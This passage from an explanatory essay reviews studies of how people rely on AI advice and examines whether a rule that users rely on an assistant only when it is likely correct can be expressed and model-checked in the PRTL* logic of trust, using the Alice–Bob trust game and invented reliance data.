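The reanalysis confirmed that ranking but showed that nearly every group did worse than the AI alone. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the rational baseline, so even someone who made perfect use of the human answers would have gained little from them. Guo and colleagues therefore consider the experiment poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. People who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of influential words, but a similar reliance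 loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the AI was the better judge. But the figure was the same for every review, so it could help only people who had some sense of which of their own answers might be wrong.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided such a mismatch by making their AI about as accurate as their participants. One of their tasks used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve results further. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations encouraged overreliance.

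Guo and colleagues agreed that people relied on the AI more than the rational level, but found that this reduced their performance very little. The benchmark restricted to the participants' own reliance levels was close to the unrestricted benchmark. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Telling users to trust the AI less would therefore have barely improved their performance, but an explanation that helped them recognise its errors could have improved it a lot.

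In the last experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues calculated a separate baseline and benchmark for each group and found that people who predicted first did better relative to what was achievable, with lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. This result is the least secure of the three, because in an appendix that repeats the analysis with a different approximation, the group that saw the AI's prediction immediately had the lower reliance loss.

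More recent work by Berger and colleagues makes a similar separation using signal detection theory, which describes how well people tell a signal from noise. They describe each advice-taker by a discrimination ability, which is how well the person tells right advice from wrong, and a response bias, which is a general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. The usual formulas convert the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice into standard normal scores. Discrimination ability is the score for right advice minus the score for wrong advice, and bias is minus half their sum.

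The invented user, who accepts 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, has a discrimination ability of 0.52 and a bias of −0.26, where a negative bias means leaning towards acceptance. The people in Berger and colleagues' combined data accepted 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, for a discrimination ability of 0.43 and a bias of +0.63. They could tell right advice from wrong nearly as well as the invented user, but were much more reluctant to accept advice. Calculating discrimination and bias doesn't require an estimate of the best possible use of the signals. Whether a bias is harmful depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate, and Berger and colleagues show that leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is better.

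### What the user has to know

Guo and colleagues' method needs the user's own answer, and the invented data show how much that answer matters. Low-confidence answers are right in 180 of 300 cases, or 60%, so a person with no view of their own should follow even those. But when the user disagrees with a low-confidence answer, the assistant is right only a third of the time. Disagreement without the confidence label is no reason to reject the assistant either, because the assistant is right in 210 of the 320 disagreements. Accuracy can't rise above 80% with only the label or only the user's first answer, but it rises to 84% with both.

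*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks measure only the value of an AI's output, whereas the value of assistance depends on the AI's and the person's information together. So we cannot specify when an assistant is likely enough to be correct without also specifying something about its user.

The rational decision-maker also knows the figures of 85% and 33%, which come from counting all 320 disagreements. A user who sees the labels "high" and "low" for the first time cannot work them out. A discrimination loss of 118% therefore shows how much room there is for improvement, but it does not show that the user was careless.

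Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers may call a participant's decision flawed only if the participant had enough information, in principle, to identify the best one. A participant who takes an umbrella because of a forecast has not erred just because it stayed dry. The decision should be judged by whether it maximised the expected score, so the participant has to know how the scoring works.

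Few experiments meet this requirement. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. The 39 that used tasks with a right answer all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten gave participants enough information, in at least one experimental condition, to support such conclusions. Only seven clearly judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay. Many reports of overreliance may therefore describe people who were responding sensibly to what they had been told.

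Hullman and colleagues distinguish four ways participants can go wrong even when they have enough information. Participants may start with mistaken beliefs about how common each outcome is, misread the display, fail to revise their beliefs correctly, or choose badly given what they believe. Guo and colleagues' discrimination loss does not separate these errors. A user who misjudges the assistant and a user who misjudges their own ability can lose the same number of correct answers, but they need different help.

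### Estimating the best possible use

Even with plenty of data, an experimenter has to estimate the rational benchmark, and the estimate can be badly wrong. The invented assistant has only two labels, each with many cases, but in a real experiment the signals include the whole text of a hotel review. If the experimenter treats each text as a unique signal, the data contain only one true answer for it, so the "rational" decision-maker in effect knows the truth.

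In the invented data, she would then resolve all 320 disagreements correctly and score 0.91. Her reliance level would be 210/320, or 0.656, so the user who slightly overrelied before would now count as underrelying. Using an overfitted benchmark therefore means judging reliance by outcome again, with perfect foresight as the standard.

Guo and colleagues calculate two bounds to deal with this. The overfitted figure is the upper bound. For the lower bound, they group similar signals into clusters, learn the best choice for each cluster from part of the data, and test those choices on the rest. Their main results use the upper bound, which can exaggerate how much people lost, but they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions. For the LSAT questions, discrimination remained the main source of loss.

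*A Decision Theoretic Framework* allows only a choice between two answers, which does not suit a task such as estimating a price, where people can settle on a figure in between. The group's later paper *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers how much useful information people's decisions leave unused. The group's 2025 paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues), defines the extra value of a signal as the best payoff achievable with the signal and the person's decisions together, minus the best payoff with the decisions alone.

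In the invented data, the assistant's answers and labels together could raise the user's score from 0.70 on the first answers to 0.84, a gain of 14 percentage points. The user gained 9.2 points, about two thirds of the possible gain. The earlier scale counts the same behaviour as a loss of 120%, because it starts from the better of the two parties, the assistant, while this one starts from the unaided user. A specification that set a limit on "lost value" would have to state which starting point it used.

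Real users can leave more of the available information unused. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total available information value. People's unaided judgements contained about 15%, which rose to only about 30% after they saw the AI's predictions.

A new experiment tested whether the measure predicts which AI will help people most. The 421 participants estimated house prices with one of two equally accurate models. One model had more to add to human judgement because it used two features that the experimenters had disguised so people could not interpret them. It reduced people's average error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations that highlighted where the model added information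 helped users of the first model, whose error fell by 6.94 points, compared with 5.88 with ordinary explanations. With the second model, which had less to add, people who saw the new explanations improved less than people who saw none.

Estimation is difficult here too. Guo and colleagues prove that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, their estimate falls short of the value under corrected decision rules by at most twice the calibration error of the statistical model behind it. On a chest X-ray task, estimates of the images' value from three such models ranged from 0.076 to 0.108. The best calibrated model gave the highest estimate, but its calibration error was 0.026, so even that estimate could be too low by as much as 0.052, about half its size.

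### When nobody agrees on the payoff

So far, every right answer has scored one point. If some errors are worse than others, the best way to use the same signals changes. Suppose the user must decide whether a scan shows a tumour, and missing one is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The user sees no tumour, but the assistant reports one with low confidence, and it is right in a third of such cases. On average, ignoring the assistant does as much harm as 10/3 false alarms, while following it does as much as 2/3 of one. The user should therefore follow an answer that is probably wrong, so a requirement to follow the assistant "only when it is likely correct" would be wrong for this task.

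People who disagree about how bad each error is can still agree on some comparisons. Guo and colleagues use an idea from the statistician David Blackwell, who called one signal more informative than another if it allows at least as good a payoff in every decision problem. For a yes/no question, it is enough to test each threshold of belief at which someone might change their decision. Guo and colleagues tested five AI models that look for heart problems in chest X-rays this way, using blood tests as the ground truth. At every threshold they tried, one model was the most informative and another was the least. A hospital could choose between those two without settling how bad a missed diagnosis is.

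This ranks assistants, not their users, but a similar argument gives a limited test of reliance. In the tumour example, a user who acts on a one-third chance of a tumour but not on an 85% chance is inconsistent, however bad they think missing a tumour would be. The test assumes that the stakes are the same in both cases and that the user knows nothing else that distinguishes them, such as a detail of the scan that the assistant overlooked.

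None of this helps when there is no correct answer to compare with, as with the persuasive cover letter or a decision about whether to leave a job. Hullman and colleagues set aside seven of their 46 studies for this reason, including some on music and film recommendations. They hold that researchers can still describe what people do, or test in a randomised experiment whether an AI changes it, but cannot call the decisions bad. Researchers could also ask people what they value, turn the answers into a scoring rule, and give that rule to new participants in a second experiment.

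Critics of such scoring warn of "value collapse", in which a clear target narrows what people care about in harmful ways. Hullman and colleagues reply that when researchers leave the goal vague, differences in behaviour may only reflect different guesses about what the experimenter wants. That is a good reply for a laboratory, where somebody has to set the task, but it is less convincing for an assistant in daily use, because job seekers have their own aims and a fixed score would measure their reliance against somebody else's.

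## How can a temporal logic describe what a user believes about an assistant?

A standard that judges users by what they could know has to mention their beliefs as well as their actions. Most temporal logics cannot express beliefs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agents built on language models, finds that temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying how such agents should behave. But in PCTL, one of the logics it covers, a probability is the probability that an event will happen, which may be very different from the probability a user assigns to it.

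In *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) introduced PRTL*, which extends a logic related to PCTL with operators for what an agent believes, wants and intends, and for how far one agent trusts another. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) developed it further in a longer paper with the same title. They had robots and driverless cars in mind, and their example of "overtrust" is a driver who died in a Tesla on autopilot. But the definitions apply to any agents, including a user and an AI assistant.

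### A game with random moves

PRTL* formulas describe a stochastic multiplayer game. The game has a set of agents, a set of states, the actions open to each agent in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agents act. A path is a sequence of states the game could go through. An agent's strategy gives the probability of each action after any history, so once every agent has a strategy, the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

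Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a trust game from the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice withholds her money, both keep what they have. If she invests it with Bob, he turns the combined $15 into $40, then either shares it equally with her or keeps it all.

If both players care only about money, Bob will keep the $40, and Alice will foresee this and not invest. Yet Huang and Kwiatkowska note that most people in experiments are willing to invest. Kuipers explained this by adding trust to the payoffs. If Bob gains the equivalent of $5 from winning Alice's trust and loses $20 from betraying it, sharing is worth $25 to him and keeping is worth $20, so it makes sense for Alice to invest and Bob to share. Huang and colleagues get the same cooperation by modelling what Bob believes about Alice.

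### What the other player cannot see

Each player has a mental state made up of goals, which are general attitudes, and an intention, which is a plan the player has committed to. Alice's goal is either active or passive. An active Alice invests with probability 0.9 and a passive Alice with probability 0.3. Bob is either an investor, who wants a profitable long-term relationship, or an opportunist, who wants a quick profit. His intention is either to share or to keep.

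Technically, each intention is just a strategy for acting. A modeller can therefore give an assistant an intention without supposing that software wants anything.

The model distinguishes an agent's "legal" intentions, which it could adopt, from its "possible" intentions, which it might really adopt. The rules of the game allow Bob to either share or keep, whatever his goal is, so both intentions are legal. But if Bob is an opportunist, he will never choose to share, so his only possible intention is to keep.

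Each player sees and remembers what both players do, but knows only their own goals and intention. Their assumptions about the other player's come from a "preference function", which is a prior and not a description of what anyone likes. It gives the probabilities that a player assigns to the other's goals and intentions before seeing how the other behaves. These may reflect past experience or social norms, and a player who knows nothing about the other can treat all the options as equally likely.

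In the example, Bob thinks Alice is active with probability 2/3. Alice thinks Bob is an investor with probability 1/2. She also thinks that an investor would share with probability 3/4 and that an opportunist would never share.

### Belief as a probability over histories

At any moment, several histories of the game may look the same to a player. When Bob sees Alice invest, he cannot tell whether an active Alice made a typical choice or a passive Alice made an unusual one. His belief in a history is its conditional probability given what he has observed, which is the probability of that history divided by the total probability of all the histories that would have looked the same to him. Huang and colleagues prove that an agent can also calculate this belief by updating it with Bayes' rule after each observation.

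After Alice invests, Bob's belief that she is active is

(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 0.6/0.7 = 6/7

or about 0.86. If she had withheld, it would have fallen to 2/9, because a passive Alice is seven times as likely to withhold.

Bob shares if he is an investor and his belief that Alice is active exceeds 0.7; otherwise he keeps the money. Since 6/7 is above this threshold, an investor shares. Any prior above 0.4375 would have been enough. One worked example in the preprint accidentally swaps the probabilities of active and passive, which makes the prior 1/3. Bob's belief would then rise only to 0.6, and he would keep the money.

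The same kind of rule could describe someone using an assistant, who adopts an answer if their belief that it is right exceeds some threshold. In the invented data set of 1,000 decisions, the assistant is right 80% of the time, so a well-informed user starts with a prior of 0.8. Suppose the assistant then gives a low-confidence answer that contradicts the user's own. This happens on 40 of the 800 questions where the assistant is right, or 5%, and on 80 of the 200 where it is wrong, or 40%. The user's belief that the answer is right should therefore fall to

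(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.04/0.12 = 1/3

Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker would use this figure. In PRTL* terms, she is an agent whose priors match the actual frequencies.

### Where the trust operators come from

The trust operators in PRTL* derive from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's theory of social trust, in which trust is a set of beliefs about another agent and a goal the truster has. They list these beliefs in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000). The truster believes that the other agent can do what is needed (competence) and will do it (disposition). She believes that she needs him, or at least that she is better off relying on him than not (dependence), and that her goal will be achieved (fulfilment). If the other agent has a mind, she also believes that he intends to act, will not waver, and is confident that he can do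 it.

Including willingness is unusual. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) compares five theories of trust, and only Castelfranchi and Falcone's includes it as a factor.

In their paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone argue against economists who wanted to replace trust with a probability. The economist Oliver Williamson had held that calling a calculated risk "trust" adds nothing. Castelfranchi and Falcone reply with the case of an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from his son's school. The father would ask his son about the boy's character and upbringing, rather than for the probability that the boy will assault her, because he needs grounds for an estimate.

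They define the degree of trust as the product of the strengths of the truster's beliefs that the other agent has the opportunity to act, is able to act and will act, but they think the product alone hides something important. Suppose a lawyer uses two AI research assistants. The first has a 95% chance of being able to find the right precedent but only a 60% chance of searching for it, and the second has the reverse. If opportunity is certain, the degree of trust is 0.57 for both. The lawyer could get better results from the first by insisting on a search, but this would hardly help with the second, which usually searches but often can't find the case.

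A person can trust someone highly and still decide not to rely on them. Castelfranchi and Falcone say the decision also depends on the person's own threshold for risk, and that some possible damage can be so great that a person will refuse to risk it, however unlikely it is.

PRTL* keeps the theory's distinction between competence and disposition, but Huang and colleagues leave out fulfilment. They also assume that the other agent will not waver, whereas in the theory this is something the trusting agent believes. When they calculate trust in Bob, they consider the intentions he might adopt now and assume that he keeps the one he adopts.

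PRTL* also leaves out the truster's goal. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues included it in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, an earlier formalisation of the theory that Castelfranchi co-authored. In their logic, which has no probabilities, Alice trusts Bob to do something only if she wants the result and believes that he can do it, that he intends to, and that doing it would bring the result about. Requiring her to want the result separates trusting Bob from merely foreseeing what he will do. In PRTL*, Alice can "trust" Bob to keep all the money even if she doesn't want him to, and Huang and colleagues give a formula of this kind as an example.

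Some recent logics of trust also do not use probabilities. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) bases an agent's beliefs on data the agent trusts, and one of its axioms is that a belief based on no trusted data is true. *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge* (2026) finds many existing formal models philosophically weak and proposes a simple logic with a single trust operator. However, PRTL* is better suited to a requirement that contains the word "likely" because it has numerical thresholds.

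### The operators

In the table, ψ stands for any statement about how the game will go, such as "Bob will share", and *q* is a threshold between 0 and 1. The formula is true if the relevant probability, averaged over the histories that Alice considers possible, is at least *q*. Each history is weighted by Alice's belief in it.

| Operator | In symbols | Probability to find for each history |
|---|---|---|
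| Belief | B≥*q*(Alice) ψ | The probability that ψ comes true |
| Competence trust | CT≥*q*(Alice, Bob) ψ | The highest probability of ψ under any legal intention of Bob's |
| Disposition trust | DT≥*q*(Alice, Bob) ψ | The lowest probability of ψ under any intention that Bob might really adopt |

Competence trust is therefore about the best Bob could do, while disposition trust is about the worst he might actually do. Formulas can also contain other formulas. For example, B≥0.7(Bob) DT≥0.5(Alice, Bob) ψ means that Bob believes, with probability at least 0.7, that Alice's disposition trust in him is at least 0.5. Such formulas have an exact meaning, although no algorithm can decide all of them.

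Suppose Alice has invested and wonders whether Bob will share. She considers two histories possible, one in which Bob is an investor and one in which he is an opportunist, and assigns each a probability of 1/2. She learns nothing about him from her own decision to invest.

| | If Bob is an investor | If Bob is an opportunist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence trust | 1 (he could share) | 1 (he could share) | 1 |
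| Disposition trust | 1 (he will share) | 0 (he will keep) | 1/2 |
| Belief | 3/4 (Alice's estimate) | 0 (Alice's estimate) | 3/8 |

The belief in the bottom row is Alice's belief once Bob has made up his mind but has not yet acted.

The choice of number affects whether Alice was right to rely on Bob. Investing means giving up a certain $10 for a chance of $20, which is worthwhile on average only if Bob shares more than half the time. At 3/8, her expected return is $7.50, so she should have kept her money. At 1/2 she breaks even, and at 1 she doubles her money. In their 2017 version of the game, Huang and Kwiatkowska suggest that Alice might invest only if her disposition trust is at least 0.7. With an even chance of meeting an opportunist, her trust would fall below that threshold.

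Huang and colleagues exchange the highest and lowest probabilities in formulas that use "at most" instead of "at least". As a result, it is true both that Alice's competence trust that Bob will share is at least 1, because he could share, and that it is at most 0, because he could keep everything. Someone who wanted to specify that a user's competence trust must not exceed 0.8 would therefore have to write "it is not the case that the trust is more than 0.8" instead of "the trust is at most 0.8".

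### Needing someone and being better off with them

PRTL* also has two operators for Castelfranchi and Falcone's idea of dependence. Alice *strongly depends* on Bob for ψ if she does not believe that ψ is likely enough as things stand, but trusts that Bob can make it so. In symbols, B≥*q* is false and CT≥*q* is true. Alice's belief is 3/8 and her competence trust is 1, so if Bob can still change his mind, she strongly depends on him for any threshold above 3/8. The definition also includes the reverse combination, which Huang and colleagues intend for cases where ψ is likely enough unless Bob adopts a certain intention.

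The 2017 paper defined strong dependence with disposition trust instead. With the same values, Alice strongly depends on Bob only for thresholds above 3/8 and up to 1/2. At a threshold of 0.6, she depends on him by the later definition but not the earlier one. Both definitions are attempts to formalise the phrase "Alice needs Bob", but they differ on whether she can need someone who may well be unwilling to help.

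Alice *weakly depends* on Bob if she is better off relying on him. The 2019 definition compares the probability of ψ she expects, given her estimates of what Bob will do, with the highest probability she could achieve by changing her own intention. A user who expects the assistant to be right 80% of the time and themselves to be right 70% of the time weakly depends on the assistant for a right answer. Liao's model of when to rely makes the same comparison. The 2017 definition instead used disposition trust and compared relying on Bob with doing nothing, which is a much lower standard if the user is competent.

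### Where a wrong belief can come from

Huang and colleagues prove that if an agent can observe the whole state of the game, its belief in any statement about the future equals that statement's actual probability in the model. Only one history is then consistent with what the agent has seen, so its prior has no effect. If Alice could see Bob's goal and intention, she would know whether he was about to share.

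A belief can therefore differ from the actual probability only if the agent cannot see everything. Such a difference does not by itself make the agent miscalibrated. Suppose a user of the invented assistant has correct priors but cannot see its confidence labels. When the assistant disagrees with the user, the user will believe it is right with probability 210/320, or about 0.66. This is too low for the high-confidence answers and too high for the low-confidence ones, but it matches the actual frequency over all the disagreements. The user is therefore calibrated, though poorly informed.

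For miscalibration, the user needs a wrong prior as well. Suppose that another user sees the labels but thinks that the assistant is right 95% of the time instead of 80%. When it gives a low-confidence answer that contradicts their own, this user's belief that it is right falls only to

(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.4) = 0.70

The user will probably adopt the answer, although such answers are right only a third of the time. The user interpreted the label and updated their belief correctly, but their initial belief was wrong.

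Alice has a similar problem. If half of the people she invests with are investors, half will share, because her decision to invest always raises an investor's belief above his threshold. But she puts the probability of sharing at only 3/8, because she thinks that one investor in four will keep the money. Because of the same mistake, if Bob keeps the money, Alice will still assign a probability of 1/5 to his being an investor, even though he must be an opportunist.

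In PRTL*, agents can be wrong about each other's mental states, but they all use the same, correct probabilities for the game's random moves. For example, Bob may misjudge whether Alice is active, but he knows that an active Alice invests 90% of the time. To represent a user who overestimates an assistant's accuracy, a modeller therefore has to include in the assistant's hidden state whether it has the right answer, and give the user a wrong prior about that.

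Hullman and colleagues describe four ways participants can go wrong. PRTL* can represent one of them, a mistaken prior, directly. A modeller could also represent a misread display as limited observation, and a bad choice as a badly chosen threshold. But PRTL* cannot represent a user who fails to update their beliefs correctly, because it defines belief as the result of applying Bayes' rule.

### Facts that the truster cannot see

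Alice's belief of 3/8 depends only on her priors and on what she has seen. Her disposition trust of 1/2 also depends on what Bob would really do. We calculated it using the fact that an investor will certainly share, which Alice does not know.

Suppose Bob's threshold for sharing were 0.9 instead of 0.7. His belief that Alice is active would still be 6/7, but that would no longer be enough, so even an investor would keep the money. Alice's disposition trust would drop from 1/2 to 0, although she had learned nothing new and her belief was still 3/8. Disposition trust therefore seems closer to a measure of how far Bob deserves her trust, given her uncertainty about his goals, than to a description of her attitude.

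Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a remark on their definition that it may be unrealistic for Alice's trust to depend on intentions she cannot observe, and they suggest using her own estimates of Bob's intentions instead. In the trust game, her disposition trust would then be 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0, or 3/8, the same as her belief. They kept the original definition partly for simplicity. Under the alternative, Bob would need a prior about Alice's priors to reason about her trust in him.

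The original definition also ignores how likely each of Bob's possible intentions is. Suppose an investor forms the intention to share 99% of the time and the intention to keep 1% of the time. Since he might adopt either, disposition trust uses the worse one, and Alice's trust falls from 1/2 to 0. But if a modeller described the same investor as having a single intention, "share with probability 0.99", her trust would be 0.495. Huang and colleagues advise modellers to allow an agent few possible intentions at a time, ideally just one. An assistant built on a language model may answer the same question well on one occasion and badly on another, so the modeller has to decide whether a bad answer comes from a different intention or from chance in carrying out the usual one.

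## Can the requirement be written in such a logic and decided by a computer?

PRTL* can express what a user does, what the user believes and how likely an event is. These are most of the terms needed to state the requirement that a user relies on an assistant only when it is likely correct. But the requirement can be translated into PRTL* in more than one way, and the translations give different results for the same user.

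### Three translations

The formulas in this table are new, not quoted from Huang and colleagues. They cover questions where the user and the assistant disagree. *Relies* is true when the user switches to the assistant's answer, and *right* is true when the assistant's answer turns out to be correct. The symbol ∀□ means "at every moment of every possible run", and ○ means "at the next step".

| Name | In words | In symbols |
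|---|---|---|
| Outcome formula | Always, if the user relies, the answer is right | ∀□(*relies* → ∀○ *right*) |
| Likelihood formula | Always, if the user relies, the answer is right with probability at least 0.9 | ∀□(*relies* → P≥0.9 ○ *right*) |
| Calibration formula | Always, if the user believes to degree 0.9 that the answer is right, it is right with probability at least 0.9 | ∀□(B≥0.9(user) ○ *right* → P≥0.9 ○ *right*) |

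A single unlucky answer makes the outcome formula false. In the invented data set of 1,000 decisions, even the best policy, switching only to high-confidence answers, violates the formula 30 times.

A switch to the assistant's answer can satisfy the likelihood formula even if that answer turns out to be wrong, but a threshold of 0.9 is too strict for this assistant. When the assistant contradicts the user, it is right 85% of the time with a high-confidence label and 33% of the time with a low-confidence one. The formula therefore forbids every switch, and the user would be right 70% of the time, compared with 84% under the best policy. A threshold of 0.5 would match the best policy by permitting a switch only when the label is high-confidence.

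The likelihood formula leaves out the user's reasons, whatever the threshold. Suppose a user adopts only long answers, and the assistant happens to give long answers only on subjects it handles well. The formula is true of this user, but the habit would fail as soon as an update made the assistant wordier.

The calibration formula includes the user's beliefs but not their reliance, so a user with perfectly accurate beliefs who adopts every answer would satisfy it. It also ignores any belief below its threshold of 0.9. The overconfident user from the previous section thinks that the assistant is right 95% of the time. When a high-confidence answer contradicts their own, this user believes it to degree 0.96. Such answers are right 85% of the time, so the user violates the formula, even though they should adopt these answers. The user should refuse contradicting low-confidence answers, and their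 belief of 0.70 in them is a much worse error, but it is below the threshold and so doesn't violate the formula.

### Whose probability?

In real life, an assistant's answer is already right or wrong when the user reads it. If the model's state records which it is, the probability that the answer is right is either 1 or 0, and the likelihood formula becomes equivalent to the outcome formula. The table avoids this with the phrase "at the next step", which means that the modeller has the answer's correctness determined by chance just after the user has decided.

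That device is not enough for the calibration formula, because P is the probability given the whole state of the model, including what the user cannot see. The calibrated user in the earlier example cannot see the confidence labels and believes the assistant to degree 0.66 whenever it disagrees. Some of those answers have a low-confidence label and a true probability of 0.33. With a threshold of 0.6, the formula is therefore false of this user, only because the user lacks information.

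One repair is to add a silent third agent to the model, an auditor who sees exactly what the user sees but has correct priors. This is the rational decision-maker of Guo and colleagues in another role. The repaired formula is

∀□(B≥0.9(user) *right* → B≥0.9(auditor) *right*)

and it compares the user's belief with the belief that the same evidence supports. It also works when the answer is already right or wrong, since the auditor doesn't know which. The auditor can improve the likelihood formula in the same way: always, if the user relies, the auditor believes that the answer is likely enough to be right.

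### The user who never relies

A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. A user who never relies on the assistant vacuously satisfies the outcome and likelihood formulas, and a user who is never 90% sure of anything vacuously satisfies the calibration formula.

To rule out such users, the specification needs a clause against underreliance, such as "always, if the user rejects the answer, its probability of being right is below 0.9", or

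∀□(*rejects* → P<0.9 ○ *right*)

A lawyer who never opens the assistant meets even this requirement, because they receive no answers and so reject none. To close this loophole, the modeller has to include the questions the lawyer could have asked and count not asking as a rejection.

If both clauses use a threshold of 0.5, only the best policy for the invented data satisfies them. This is because the questions are yes/no, so when the user and the assistant disagree, one of them must be right. The assistant is then more likely to be right than the user exactly when it is more likely to be right than wrong. With more than two possible answers, the two conditions are no longer equivalent. Under Liao's model, it can be right to follow an assistant that is probably wrong if the user is even more likely to be wrong, but a threshold of 0.5 forbids it.

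The specification should therefore compare two probabilities, but the operators P and B each compare one probability with a fixed number. One workaround is a long list of alternatives: the assistant's probability is at least 0.01 and the user's is below 0.01, or the assistant's is at least 0.02 and the user's is below 0.02, and so on up to 1. At least one alternative holds whenever the assistant's probability is higher than the user's by one percentage point or more.

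PRTL*'s weak dependence operator compares two expected probabilities directly. Huang and colleagues suggest that, in a model with rewards, it could compare expected rewards, which would account for the stakes. But the operator uses the user's own estimates, so someone who overrates the assistant can "weakly depend" on it even when they would do better alone.

### Why RAIR does not fit

The formulas above allow no lapses. Replacing "in every run" with "with probability at least 0.95" is of limited help, because the probability still applies to the whole run. A user who follows the rule on 99% of questions has a 37% chance of getting through 100 questions without a lapse. A requirement on a rate such as RAIR or RSR would be more sensible.

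These rates are conditional frequencies. RAIR is the probability that the user switches, given that the user was initially wrong and the assistant was right. PRTL* has no operator for "given that", and neither of the two obvious substitutes works.

One substitute is to require a 70% chance of switching in every state where the user is wrong and the assistant is right. The invented user has an overall RAIR of 0.70, but if they know only the label, they switch to about 77% of high-confidence answers and 40% of low-confidence ones. They would fail this requirement on low-confidence answers, even though their average exactly meets the specification.

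The other substitute is to work out the joint probability in advance. In the invented data, the user's first answer is wrong and the assistant's is right on 21% of questions, so a RAIR of 0.70 means that the user switches from a wrong answer to a right one on 14.7% of all questions. PRTL* can express "at least 0.147". But if a better assistant raises the 21% to 25% and the user makes no more of these switches than before, RAIR falls to 0.59 while the formula stays true. The formula's author would have to recalculate the threshold for every new version of the assistant.

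### What a computer can decide

The outcome and likelihood formulas are easier to check because they contain no beliefs. If each agent's intentions follow a fixed pattern, the model is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state. Huang and colleagues note that an algorithm can then check such formulas in polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Tools such as PRISM and Storm already check properties of Markov chains.

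The chain for the invented user is small. Each question leads to a high-confidence disagreement with probability 0.20, a low-confidence disagreement with probability 0.12, or agreement. The user switches in 77% of the high-confidence disagreements and 40% of the low-confidence ones. A model checker given the likelihood formula with a threshold of 0.5 would return the path on which the user switches to a low-confidence answer, which happens on 4.8% of questions.

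Beliefs make the problem much harder. Huang and colleagues prove that model checking PRTL* is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every model and formula. This is true even if the formula mentions only one agent's beliefs.

The proof uses a probabilistic automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter moves the machine to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. A word's acceptance probability is the probability that it leaves the machine in an "accepting" state. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine and every number ε, whether some word has an acceptance probability of at least ε. Words can be any length, so checking them one by one can never show that no such word exists.

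Huang and colleagues convert any such machine into a PRTL* model with a single agent. Letters arrive at random, and the agent sees them but not the machine's state. After the agent has seen a word, its degree of belief that the machine is in an accepting state equals that word's acceptance probability. The formula "there is a run on which the agent eventually believes to degree ε that the machine is in an accepting state" is therefore true exactly when a suitable word exists. An algorithm that could decide all PRTL* formulas would also solve the automata problem, which no algorithm can solve.

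A user who reads an assistant's messages without seeing its inner state is in much the same position as this agent. To refute the calibration formula, a model checker has to find a conversation after which the user's belief is at least 0.9 and the true probability is lower. Conversations, like words, can go on indefinitely, and each message can move the belief to a value it has never had.

Some individual models can still be checked despite this result. For example, the trust game between Alice and Bob ends after a few moves, and a person can work out all the beliefs in it by hand.

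A user's behaviour may depend on their beliefs. For example, they might adopt an answer whenever their belief in it exceeds a threshold. The model checker then has to work out what the user will do before it can check the formula. Huang and colleagues prove that this step is undecidable too.

### Three restricted versions

Huang and colleagues identify three fragments of PRTL* that an algorithm can decide. The complexity of two of them is described in terms of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, though it may need exponential time. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and PSPACE-complete if it is also in the class.

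| Fragment | What it can express | Main restrictions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | Beliefs of several agents, a fixed number of steps ahead | No "always" or "until" | PSPACE-hard; solvable in exponential time |
| PRTL₁* | "Always" and "until", combined with beliefs | One agent's beliefs, never nested or inside a probability; intentions independent of beliefs; stable beliefs | PSPACE-complete |
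| PQRTL₁* | "Once a fact is true, the agent will, with a given probability, eventually be certain of it" | This pattern only; the fact must stay true | Polynomial time |

PRTL₁* seems to suit the calibration formula, which contains "always" and one agent's belief, but the requirement of stable beliefs is an obstacle. If the model returns to the same state and the agent still considers the same situations possible, the agent's relevant beliefs must be the same as before. Users can therefore learn by ruling possibilities out, but not by gradually becoming more confident.

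Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be strong, and right 95% of the time, or weak, and right 60% of the time. The user's belief that it is strong rises from 0.50 to 0.61 after one right answer, and to 0.99 after ten in a row. The user never rules out either possibility, so PRTL₁* excludes this user. The restriction exists because Huang and colleagues traced the undecidable cases to beliefs that can move up and down as the agent returns to the same situation.

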